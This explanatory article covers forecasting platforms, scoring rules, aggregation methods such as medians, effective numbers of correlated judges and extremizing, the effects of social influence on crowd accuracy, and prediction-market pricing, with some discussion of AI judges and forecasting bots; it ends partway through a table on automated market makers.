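# Forecasting platforms, crowd review and what they show about combining human and AI judgement

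## How group judgements are collected, scored and combined

A collective intelligence network is a platform that puts questions or items to many people or programs, gathers their judgements and combines them by a rule. Examples include Metaculus, a website where users post probabilities for future events; prediction markets; Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts; and the peer review that scientific journals use to choose what they publish. These systems developed with human participants. Language models (AI systems trained to predict text, of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude) began taking part in 2024 and are now the main source of judgements in some of them.

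The idea that a crowd can estimate more accurately than its individual members is more than a century old. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition at an English agricultural fair, where around 800 people estimated the weight of an ox. The ox weighed 1,198 lb. The median estimate, the middle one when all are listed in order, was 1,207 lb. It was off by 0.75%, and the average individual error was far greater (Dietrich and List, 2026, *Collective intelligence through aggregation*).

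"Collective intelligence" often has a wider meaning than this. *Harnessing Crowds* (Malone, Laubacher and Dellarocas, 2009) defines it broadly enough to include families and armies. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) distinguishes the "wisdom of crowds", in which a rule combines independent judgements, from collective intelligence, which arises when members work together and respond to each other. Forecasting platforms and review systems are mostly examples of the wisdom of crowds, although their members can often read each other's arguments.

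Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers must judge which of two model answers is better, whether a safety result would replicate and which lines of work deserve funding, and often nobody can check the right answer at the time. A dependable way to combine many fallible opinions would therefore be useful. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes how developers already combine opinions in training pipelines. Several language models judge which of two responses is preferable, and an example stays in the training data only if enough of them agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they make their mistakes independently.

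### The working parts

Malone and colleagues sort nearly 250 web-based systems by who does a task, why they do it, what they do and how. For a system that produces a judgement, it helps to separate six parts: the question, the members, the report each member makes, the incentive, the aggregation rule and the feedback. One of their cases, a prediction market inside Microsoft, has all six. The company wanted to know when a project would be complete (the question). Employees (the members) bought and sold shares in predictions about it (the report). Markets of this kind reward correct predictions with money or points (the incentive). The share price turned the trades into a probability (the aggregation rule). Within minutes of the market opening, the price had dropped to a level that implied a 1% chance of finishing on time. The managers, who had thought everything was on schedule, investigated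 because of the price (the feedback) and found problems. The project finished three months late.

Forecasting polls, prediction markets and review systems differ mainly in what members report and how their reports are combined. In a forecasting poll, each member gives a probability, and a formula combines the answers. In a prediction market, members trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. In a review system, members rate an item, such as a manuscript, and a formula or an editor turns the ratings into a decision. Community Notes uses a formula based on bridging, which ranks items by approval from people who usually disagree rather than by total approval.

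A forecasting question also needs a resolution, the official decision on how it turned out, which is easy to make when the question is well written. One question in a Metaculus tournament was whether the chat company Discord would announce plans for a stock market listing before July 1, 2025. The event and the date were both checkable, and the question resolved "no".

A forecasting group may be open to anyone or restricted to people with a track record. A superforecaster is a person selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. A pro forecaster is someone with a strong record whom Metaculus pays to set a human benchmark. A forecasting bot combines a language model with a program that searches for information, produces forecasts and submits them. A hybrid group combines human and AI contributions into one judgement.

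People take part for money, for enjoyment or a cause, or for recognition, which Malone and colleagues call money, love and glory. The type of incentive affects the quality of the reports as well as their number. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) warns that badly designed incentives can increase the pressure to conform and produce a superficial consensus. A member who gains by agreeing with the majority has little reason to report information that others lack.

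Feedback can do similar damage. In the MusicLab experiment, summarised in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), participants evaluated songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked the songs by earlier downloads. Songs with an early lead gained visibility and then more downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but which ones varied widely between identical set-ups, so the final ranking depended partly on early chance. However, *The network science of collective intelligence* (Centola, 2022) finds that communication between members sometimes improves a crowd's estimate and sometimes worsens it, and that the most reliable gains come from networks in which attention is not concentrated on a few members.

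### Scoring a probability

A single outcome does not make a 70% forecast right or wrong, so a platform needs a numerical score. The most common is the Brier score, which comes from the United States Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that scoring schemes tempted forecasters to "hedge", or forecast something other than what they expected in order to score better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

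Brier's formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those on today's usual scale of 0 to 1. His worked example has ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. On today's scale, the forecasts average about 0.095. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome removes the incentive to misreport. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so an honest report gives the best (lowest) expected score. Using the unsquared gap would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 70% would then score 0.42 on average with an honest report but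 0.30 with a report of 100%. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters can get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they actually believe. A rule is proper if honest reporting does at least as well as any alternative. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Its penalty for confident mistakes is much heavier than the Brier score's, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Gneiting and Raftery also show that "skill scores", which rescale a forecaster's result against a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying score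 is proper.

Forecasters' scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of questions, because a low Brier score may reflect either skill or easy questions. One response is Metaculus's peer score, which measures how much better a forecaster did than the others on the same question.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecaster had said less than 20%, which is consistent with the forecasts, but only half the time when the forecaster had said 80% or more. Rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, so the forecasts were informative, but the high ones were much too high. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

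Forecasts need to be sharp as well as calibrated. Sharpness is Gneiting and Raftery's term for how concentrated the predictions are; for rain, that means probabilities close to 0 or 1. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. The Brier score is a convenient summary because it rewards both qualities together, but a platform cannot tell from a single score which of the two a forecaster lacks.

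### Rules for combining judgements

An aggregation rule turns many judgements into one, such as a median, a weighted average or a market price. The choice of rule can matter a good deal. If one visitor to Galton's fair had guessed that the ox weighed a million pounds, the median would not have changed, but the average of 800 guesses would have roughly doubled. The median also has a democratic justification, as Dietrich and List note: with an odd number of members, it is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another majority considers not too low. The average uses more of the information in the reports because it responds to how far apart they are, but this also lets one careless or dishonest member move it.

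Neither the median nor the average guarantees consistent results when questions are linked. Dietrich and List give the example of three economists who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each economist's first two numbers multiply to give the third. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a total of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. Averages can be inconsistent in the same way. A platform that asks many related questions and combines the answers to each one separately can therefore publish forecasts that cannot all be true, even though each member's own forecasts were consistent.

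### Why an average beats its average member

For squared error, the benefit of averaging follows from an exact identity, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). Write pᵢ for the forecast of member i, p̄ for the average of the n forecasts and y for the outcome. Then

(p̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

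The squared error of the average equals the mean individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the full proof. Each member's error is the difference between their estimate and the average, plus the difference between the average and the outcome. Squaring that sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross terms cancel over the whole group because deviations from an average add up to zero, and rearranging the remaining terms gives the identity. It also holds for weighted averages, provided that the weights are not negative and add up to one.

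Take three forecasts of 60%, 70% and 90% for an event that happens. Their average is 73.3%.

| Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1600 | 0.0178 |
| 70% | 0.0900 | 0.0011 |
| 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0278 |
| Mean | 0.0867 | 0.0156 |

The mean individual error is 0.0867 and the spread is 0.0156, so the error of the average should be their difference, 0.0711. Calculating it directly gives the same result, since the average falls 0.2667 short of 1 and the square of 0.2667 is 0.0711.

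Because the spread can never be negative, the average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average. Individual members can still beat it, as the member who said 90% easily did with a score of 0.01. A platform that could identify such members in advance would do better to rely on them, so the case for averaging rests largely on the difficulty of doing so.

More disagreement does not always make a group more accurate. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that greater diversity may also raise the members' average error. If the 60% forecaster above had said 30%, the spread would have quadrupled, from 0.0156 to 0.0622. But the mean individual error would have more than doubled, to 0.1967, and the error of the average would have risen from 0.0711 to 0.1344. Extra spread helps only when it is larger than the increase in mean individual error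 that comes with it. Discussion among members tends to narrow the spread, so it helps the group if mean individual error falls by more than the spread does.

### Correlated errors and the effective number of judges

The identity describes one question after the outcome is known. A platform deciding whether to recruit fifty more members needs to predict how the error will shrink as the group grows. That depends on error correlation, the degree to which members are wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

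Suppose that n judges are equally noisy, each with error variance s², and that every pair has error correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors has n terms of s², one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Only (1 − r)/n shrinks as judges join. The rest, rs², stays however many there are. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) carries out the same derivation for AI agents that vote after a debate, and then asks how many fully independent judges would give the same variance. The answer is the effective number of judges:

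n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Error correlation r | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A hundred judges count as about 9.2 independent ones when the correlation between them, r, is 0.1, and about 1.7 when r is 0.6. Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of a large group, and at 0.6 members beyond the first few add almost nothing. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived such bounds for expert estimates in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low". Measured correlations between AI models are often high enough to matter, as Hossain and colleagues found for panels of AI judges.

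The effective number describes the variance of an average, so it is a good guide for averaged probabilities but only a rough warning for majority votes, because it does not determine how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses the example of judges who all copy one common verdict with probability r and otherwise decide independently. With 101 judges, each right 60% of the time, and r at 0.1, the effective number is again about 9.2. Nine independent judges of this quality would reach a correct majority about 73% of the time, but the actual panel does so about 94% of the time, because on nine occasions in ten all 101 judges decide independently. Other patterns of dependence with the same r would give other results.

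### Bias that all members share

The variance formula assumes that the judges' errors average to zero over many questions. If all the judges instead share a bias of b, the expected squared error of their average becomes b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n), and adding judges does not reduce b².

Suppose fairgoers all tend to overestimate an animal's weight by 50 lb, perhaps because its breed looks heavier than it is. Their guesses vary around that shared overestimate with a standard deviation of 100 lb, and any two guessers' errors have a correlation of 0.1. A single guesser's typical (root-mean-square) error is 112 lb. Averaging a hundred guesses reduces it to 60 lb, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 59 lb. Taking the median instead would not help, because the bias shifts the median too.

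Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The study treated the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Reweighting the votes cannot recover the correct label for those pairs, because none of the models chose it.

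Correcting a shared bias takes information from outside the group, and resolved questions are the most obvious source. If events that a platform's average put at 70% have happened 85% of the time, the operator can adjust future averages upward, much as Brier advised his rain forecaster to do. This works when the bias is consistent. If the members' shared errors are too high on some questions and too low on others, a fixed adjustment can't correct them, and the group needs members who use different evidence or reason differently.

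## Forecasting platforms that poll their members

Metaculus is a forecasting poll that the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded in 2015. By September 2022 its members had made over a million predictions on more than 6,000 questions, according to Metaculus' *They Say The First Million Is the Hardest* (2022). In early 2025 Metaculus reported over 3,000 forecasters in a contest it ran with the blogger Scott Alexander, double the previous year's number. A contest it ran with the investment firm Bridgewater had over 17,000 registrations, more than ten times the previous year's. Registrations are a loose measure of activity, since people can sign up and never forecast.

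### One question from start to finish

Two careful readers could disagree about whether a country's economy has weakened, so a question about it needs a narrower form, such as whether the unemployment rate that the national statistics office publishes next Saturday will be above 5%. Any logged-in member can propose a question, and moderators choose which to accept and edit those. The resolution criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract, state the source, the threshold and the date. The criteria settle the outcome even if the background text suggests something else. When the date of the answer is known in advance, the question should close just before it.

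Members enter a probability and can revise it until the question closes. The table follows a Metaculus example in which three people forecast a question that is open for five days and resolves "yes". Cedar joins on the second day, and Bailey withdraws after the third.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | +96 |
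| Bailey | 60% | 60% | 60% | – | – | +10 |
| Cedar | – | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | −106 |
| Median | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% | |

The bottom row is a plain median. The forecast that Metaculus publishes, the Community Prediction, is a weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side. Metaculus keeps only each member's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest ten hold about 43% of the weight, and the newest thirteen hold just over half. News can therefore shift the published figure before most members have returned to the site, while a single wild forecast still has little effect. The rule relies on newer forecasts containing newer information, and it would give the same extra weight to a run of careless newcomers.

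By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime (about five weeks for a question open for a year) unless the member reaffirms it. It also excludes bots from the Community Prediction by default. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not anchor later ones. It stays hidden longer on many tournament questions, because members could otherwise earn a decent score by copying the crowd.

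Members receive their scores after administrators resolve the question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as the average difference between a member's logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. On the second day of the example, the logarithms of the three forecasts are −0.22 for Alex, −0.51 for Bailey and −1.61 for Cedar. Alex leads Bailey by 0.29 and Cedar by 1.39, an average of 0.84, or 84 points. The day is a fifth of the question's lifetime, so it adds about 17 points to Alex's total. Days without a forecast count as zero, so members who expect to beat the others gain by starting early.

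The peer scores on any question add up to zero. This gives members a reason to keep good arguments to themselves, since an argument that improves other members' forecasts lowers its author's score. Metaculus partly offsets this with medals for useful comments and well-written questions. In tournaments, a member's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their summed peer scores, which rewards people who forecast every question. Metaculus considers this rule essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. With only a few, a large win is worth so much that taking a gamble can increase a member's expected prize money.

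For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus' Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.108. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who was always 88% sure would score about the same, but the score also depends on how easy the questions were. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that the Community Prediction placed in the 99.5th percentile of Alexander's 2023 contest and the 97.7th percentile in 2024, though Metaculus selected those comparisons itself. Collins' *Forecasting Platforms* describes a more independent comparison, a 2022 study of early COVID-19 forecasting that pooled human forecasts from Metaculus and a similar site, Good Judgment Open. The pooled forecasts did about as well as an ensemble of computational models, beating it on three of six predictions of new cases and four of six predictions of deaths, but this is a small number of predictions.

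### The Good Judgment Project

The largest test of these methods began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched a four-year forecasting tournament. Five teams gave probabilities for about 500 geopolitical questions, such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania, beat four teams from other universities and companies. Paal reviews the results in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*. By the project's own account, its best forecasts were 35–72% more accurate than those of the other teams. They also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 34%.

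The project recruited 3,365 volunteers, who submitted probabilities on a website and could discuss the questions there. Some received training material, which took about an hour to read and covered calibration, common biases, how to start from the past frequency of similar events, and how to update on new evidence. Some worked in teams, sharing information and dividing up the research. The organisers named the top 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together. An algorithm then combined the individual and team forecasts.

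Selecting good forecasters had the largest effect. Superforecasters scored 30–40% better than the whole pool. Some people reach the top of any tournament by luck, so the benefit of selection should be measured on questions asked after the selection was made. Teamwork helped somewhat overall, and Tetlock estimated that superforecasters working in teams did 23% better than those working alone. The best combined forecasts, from small teams of superforecasters, beat the combined forecast of all the project's members by 10%. This gap is much smaller than the one between individuals, as the identity for averages would suggest, because combining forecasts removes much of the individual error that makes ordinary forecasters worse. An organisation that can't identify superforecasters may therefore lose less than their individual scores imply.

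A Norwegian tournament casts some doubt on how much training and teams contributed. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) began it in 2017 and attracted 1,375 participants, who answered 240 questions over three years. The average forecast horizon was 521 days, about four times as long as in the American tournament. Participants had a week to answer each question and could not update their answers. They received no training, and the best were not in teams. Even so, the top group had a standardised Brier score of −0.36, against −0.37 for the initial forecasts of the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters. (Standardised scores measure distance from an average, and lower is better.) The two tournaments used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the finding that selection matters most.

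Another complication is that superforecasters may succeed largely by working harder, in which case an organisation that wants their accuracy has to pay for the hours. The Good Judgment Project did not record how long people spent on each question, but its most accurate members updated often and were unusually determined, and some wrote programs to help with their research. FFI did measure time, and its superforecasters spent 1.83 minutes per question, compared with an average of 1.32. Paal doubts that such short times include the research.

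### Weighting members by their record

The Good Judgment Project's algorithm gave more weight to members who had good records and updated their forecasts frequently. The effect of this weighting is hard to isolate because the algorithm made other adjustments too, and the 10% advantage of the best combined forecasts also reflects selection and teamwork.

Metaculus offers a cleaner comparison. Until November 2024 it maintained a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which used a model to calibrate and weight each member. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. Over a larger set of questions, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives 0.122 against 0.127. The gain may have been small because the Community Prediction, a recency-weighted median, had already removed much of the noise that the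 model could have corrected.

Elaborate aggregation rules do better in other data. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, found that most of the aggregation methods they tested beat both the simple average and the median. Given these mixed results, a platform should probably test a rule on its own resolved questions before adopting it.

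### Extremizing

The Good Judgment Project's algorithm also extremized the combined forecast, or pushed it away from 50%, because each member holds only part of the evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would be more confident.

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Each piece of evidence multiplies the starting odds of 1 by 2.33, so the two together give 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, which is a probability of 84%. Extremizing approximates this by multiplying the logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, by a factor a:

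log-odds of the new forecast = a × log-odds of the average

For an average of 70%, the log-odds are ln(2.33) = 0.847. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.271, which corresponds to odds of 3.56, or a probability of 78%. The correct factor for two forecasters is 2 if their evidence is entirely separate and 1 if it is identical, because in that case the second forecaster adds nothing.

Extremizing therefore overshoots when members share their evidence. If everyone has read the same opinion polls and 70% is the right conclusion from them, moving the forecast to 78% raises the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.217. Forecasts from teammates who discuss their sources need less adjustment than forecasts from strangers. The Good Judgment Project allowed for this by varying the adjustment with the diversity of its forecasters. Overconfident members cause a similar problem, because their average may already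 be too far from 50%.

The adjustment can also push forecasts in the wrong direction when 50% is a poor starting point. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Two forecasters each find independent evidence that doubles the odds, so both say 2 to 9, or 18%. Together the evidence supports 4 to 9, or 31%. But multiplying the log-odds of 18% by 1.5 gives 9.5%, which is below the original 10%. In such cases, the adjustment should move the forecast away from the base rate rather than from 50%. That requires the platform to know the base rate, and unusual political events may not have an obvious one.

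### How many forecasters are enough

Dillon, in *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, studied 626 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions with horizons of under a year. He scored each Community Prediction a quarter of the way through the question's life, to limit the influence of late news. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score about 0.012 lower. The 95% confidence interval ran from an improvement of 0.026 to a worsening of 0.002, so it narrowly includes no relationship. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that going from 8 to 128 forecasters is like replacing a well-calibrated 73% forecast with a well-calibrated 82% one.

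Questions that attract a crowd may differ from those that do not, so Dillon also followed individual questions as forecasters joined. For 163 questions that had between 32 and 90 forecasters, the scores were:

| Forecasters so far | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.193 |
| 32 | 0.179 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first eight forecasters. Dillon concluded that he would trust a forecast from 10 people about as much as one from 30. Still, the later gains are larger than averaging out random error would explain. If members' errors were equally noisy and equally correlated, going from 2 to 8 forecasters would help four times as much as going from 8 to 32, but it helped only about twice as much. The later forecasters had seen more news, which may explain some of the difference.

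A reader of Dillon's post tried to remove the effect of time by drawing random samples from the forecasts standing just before each question closed. In these samples, accuracy improved with more forecasters, up to about 100. The reader also found that popular questions looked easier mainly because more of them had nearly certain answers. Together, the results suggest that a platform should get about ten forecasters on every question before seeking a hundred on any. Dillon warns that forecasts on questions with few forecasters may be accurate because the site's most committed members make them, so ten newcomers might not match the accuracy he found.

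### When members see each other's estimates

Dillon found little sign that Metaculus forecasters copy the Community Prediction, which they can see once the hidden period ends, although critics have suggested that many do. Copying should make forecasts bunch around the median, but the range containing the middle half of them stayed at about 21 percentage points as a question went from 8 to 32 forecasters. The median also kept moving, by an average of 7 points between the 16th and 32nd forecasters.

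In an early experiment on social influence that Centola reviews, people who saw others' estimates converged on similar answers and became more confident in them. The researchers took this as evidence that social influence damages the wisdom of crowds. A reanalysis of the same data found that the group's estimate had not changed significantly, while individual estimates had become significantly more accurate.

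Later experiments varied whose answers people could see. In decentralised networks, where everyone has a similar number of contacts, influence reliably improved the group average compared with groups whose members answered alone, though the effect was reliably detectable only in networks of more than about 30 people. In centralised networks, where one person has far more contacts than the rest, influence sometimes significantly improved the average and sometimes significantly worsened it.

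The size and direction of people's revisions explain the difference. Take three people who guess 100, 130 and 160 when the true value is 100, and let them revise in various ways:

| How they revise | New guesses | Average | Squared error of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one revises | 100, 130, 160 | 130 | 900 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 115, 130, 145 | 130 | 900 |
| The most accurate person stays; the others move halfway to the average | 100, 130, 145 | 125 | 625 |
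| Everyone moves halfway to the most accurate person | 100, 115, 130 | 115 | 225 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the least accurate person | 130, 145, 160 | 145 | 2,025 |

When everyone moves equally towards the average, their guesses become less diverse but the group's answer doesn't improve. The group does better if accurate members revise less than inaccurate ones, which Centola calls a positive revision coefficient. The experiments found this pattern consistently in decentralised networks. In the third row, the spread of the guesses falls by 250, but the mean individual squared error falls by 525, so the average becomes more accurate.

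The last two rows correspond to a centralised network, where the group's accuracy depends on whether the central person pulls it towards the truth or away from it. In a biased group, most members are on the wrong side of the truth, so a central person picked at random will usually make the group less accurate. Putting accurate members at the centre works when people can see one another's track records, but these are often unavailable when a decision is made.

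Centola reports that showing people the average of others' estimates has much the same effect as showing them the individual estimates, which is encouraging for a platform that displays a median. However, very large open discussions can become centralised, because a few loud or charismatic people get most of the attention. The reason accurate people revise less is also unclear. They may be more confident, but confident people are not always more accurate, and in a group with a strong bias they can even be less accurate.

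The benefit is much less dependable when people choose between options instead of estimating a quantity. Suppose a committee must say whether a project will cost more than €50 million, and the true cost is €52 million. Three members guess €55 million and the fourth guesses zero, so their average is about €41 million. If all four move halfway towards it, the average of their squared errors falls, but the three who were right now guess about €48 million and give the wrong answer. Groups facing such choices can exchange numerical estimates before they vote, which improved doctors' treatment decisions in one set of experiments, but the committee example shows that this does not always help.

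Influence does a different kind of harm when members are searching for a solution to a complex problem. In another experiment, teams of data scientists worked on problems with many promising but inferior solutions. None of the teams whose members could all see each other's work found the best solution, while half of the sparsely connected teams did. The fully connected teams copied early successes too quickly. Members of forecasting platforms do some of this kind of searching, for instance when they look for a relevant precedent or an overlooked source, and they may do it better if they work independently for longer.

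### Practical limits

Writing questions takes more work than collecting the answers. The whole FFI tournament took less than half of one researcher's working year, mostly spent producing the questions. Metaculus moderators approve only about as many questions as members can properly attend to.

Even carefully worded questions can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. One Metaculus question asked when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", which researchers define differently depending on the method and on what they count as energy going in. Metaculus annuls questions like this, so nobody receives a score. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the wording is clear but the facts are not. It did this with a question about whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022, because some soldiers had evidently entered in February but no reliable count existed. Administrators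 could not leave the question open to see whether a clearer case followed, because it could then resolve only as "yes" or "ambiguous", and forecasters would have had an incentive to predict "yes" regardless of what they believed. For its most important questions, Metaculus names a person or panel in advance to decide the outcome. This reduces the number of unresolved cases, but forecasters then have to predict partly how that person or panel will judge.

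In Dillon's data, the most popular 5% of questions drew far more forecasters than the rest. Yes-or-no questions also drew more forecasters than numerical or date questions, with medians of 75 and 38 respectively among questions from 2019 and 2020. Dillon had earlier found that Metaculus was poorly calibrated on resolved questions with horizons of more than a year.

There is little evidence that better forecasts lead to better decisions. According to Paal, US intelligence has not adopted the methods that won its own tournament, although FFI's costs suggest that they are affordable. Collins notes that there are few public case studies of companies using forecasting platforms successfully. Part of the difficulty is what Tetlock calls the trade-off between rigour and relevance. A platform can score forecasts of next quarter's sales, but an executive may need to know whether to enter the market,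 and nobody can resolve that by looking up a number.

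## Prediction markets

A standard "Yes" contract in a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. When it costs 60 cents, someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. Someone who thinks the event is 50% likely expects to gain the same amount from a "No" contract, which costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the event does not happen. Demand for Yes contracts raises the Yes price and demand for No contracts lowers it. Newspapers report a Yes price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. Traders set the weight of their own opinions by choosing how much to stake, whereas in a poll the operator decides how much weight each member gets.

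The two largest markets are Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. Their combined monthly volume rose from $2 billion in July 2025 to $53 billion in July 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), and was $47 billion in August. Sports made up 79% of the July total and politics less than 2%, so total volume is a poor guide to how much money is traded on a question about an election or a war.

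### Reading a price as a probability

A market price can differ from the average of traders' beliefs. Suppose that all traders have the same amount of money, stake all of it and ignore risk. At a price of 60 cents, a Yes buyer pays 60 cents and a No buyer pays 40 cents for each pair of contracts. Yes buyers therefore stake 60% of the money and make up 60% of the traders. They must think the chance is above 60%, and the other 40% of traders must think it is lower. The average belief could be as low as 36%, if the Yes buyers are barely above 60% and the No buyers are sure the event won't happen, or as high as 84%, if the Yes buyers are certain it will happen and the No buyers are barely below 60%. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives the general limits for a price of p as p² and 2p − p², which the economist Charles Manski derived.

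Few people stake everything they have, and their attitude to risk affects how much each belief counts towards the price. Bürgi and colleagues review later work showing that the price equals the average belief if beliefs are spread symmetrically and traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. This does not hold under the other attitudes to risk in the same standard family. Some traders also buy contracts as insurance and may accept a price that their own forecast would not justify. For example, an environmental hedge fund hedged with a Kalshi contract tied to a Californian auction of carbon allowances, according to UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*, though hedging is a small share of institutional trading there.

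Trading fees leave small pricing errors uncorrected. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an offer at price P a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, which is 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents. A trader who was sure that the right probability was 51% would have expected to lose money by buying at 50 cents. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* models a market where the price would equal the true probability if there were no fees. In that model, equal trading fees on both sides preserve the equality, while a fee on winnings generally breaks it.

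Long waits distort prices further because traders have to put up their stakes in advance. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year, and the Yes contract costs 4 cents. Correcting the price means buying No at 96 cents for an expected payout of 99 cents, a return of 3.1%. Anyone who can earn 4% in a savings account has no reason to make this trade, unless the platform pays interest on the stake. The price can therefore stay at four times the right probability even if every well-informed trader knows it is wrong.

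### Order books and automated market makers

Kalshi matches traders through an order book, a public list of offers. "Makers" post offers and "takers" accept them. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the book, six days before the official figure, for a contract on whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April 2025. A taker could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. After the fee, buying Yes made sense only for someone who put the probability above about 33.5%, and buying No only for someone who put it below about 26.6%. Anyone whose estimate fell between the two could only post an offer and wait. The prices therefore left a range about seven percentage points wide, although the website showed 28%, the price of the last trade. Only $33.60 worth of Yes contracts was on sale at the best price.

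An order book works badly when few people want to trade at the same moment. The economist Robin Hanson's solution was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. His design acts as a simple scoring rule when there is little trading and as a market maker when there is a lot, as Hanson explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*. Gnosis' *LMSR Primer* gives the cost function behind it:

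C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

Here qᵢ is the net number of shares of outcome i that the program has sold, and b sets how much trading it takes to move the price. Traders pay the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same term over all outcomes, so the prices add up to 1.

With b = 100 and no shares sold, C is 100 ln 2 = 69.3, and Yes and No are each priced at 50%. A trader who buys 50 Yes shares raises C to 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1) = 97.4. The trader pays the difference, 28.1, and the price of Yes rises to 62.2%.

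| Yes shares sold | Total paid | New price | Operator's loss if Yes wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.1 | 62.2% | 21.9 |
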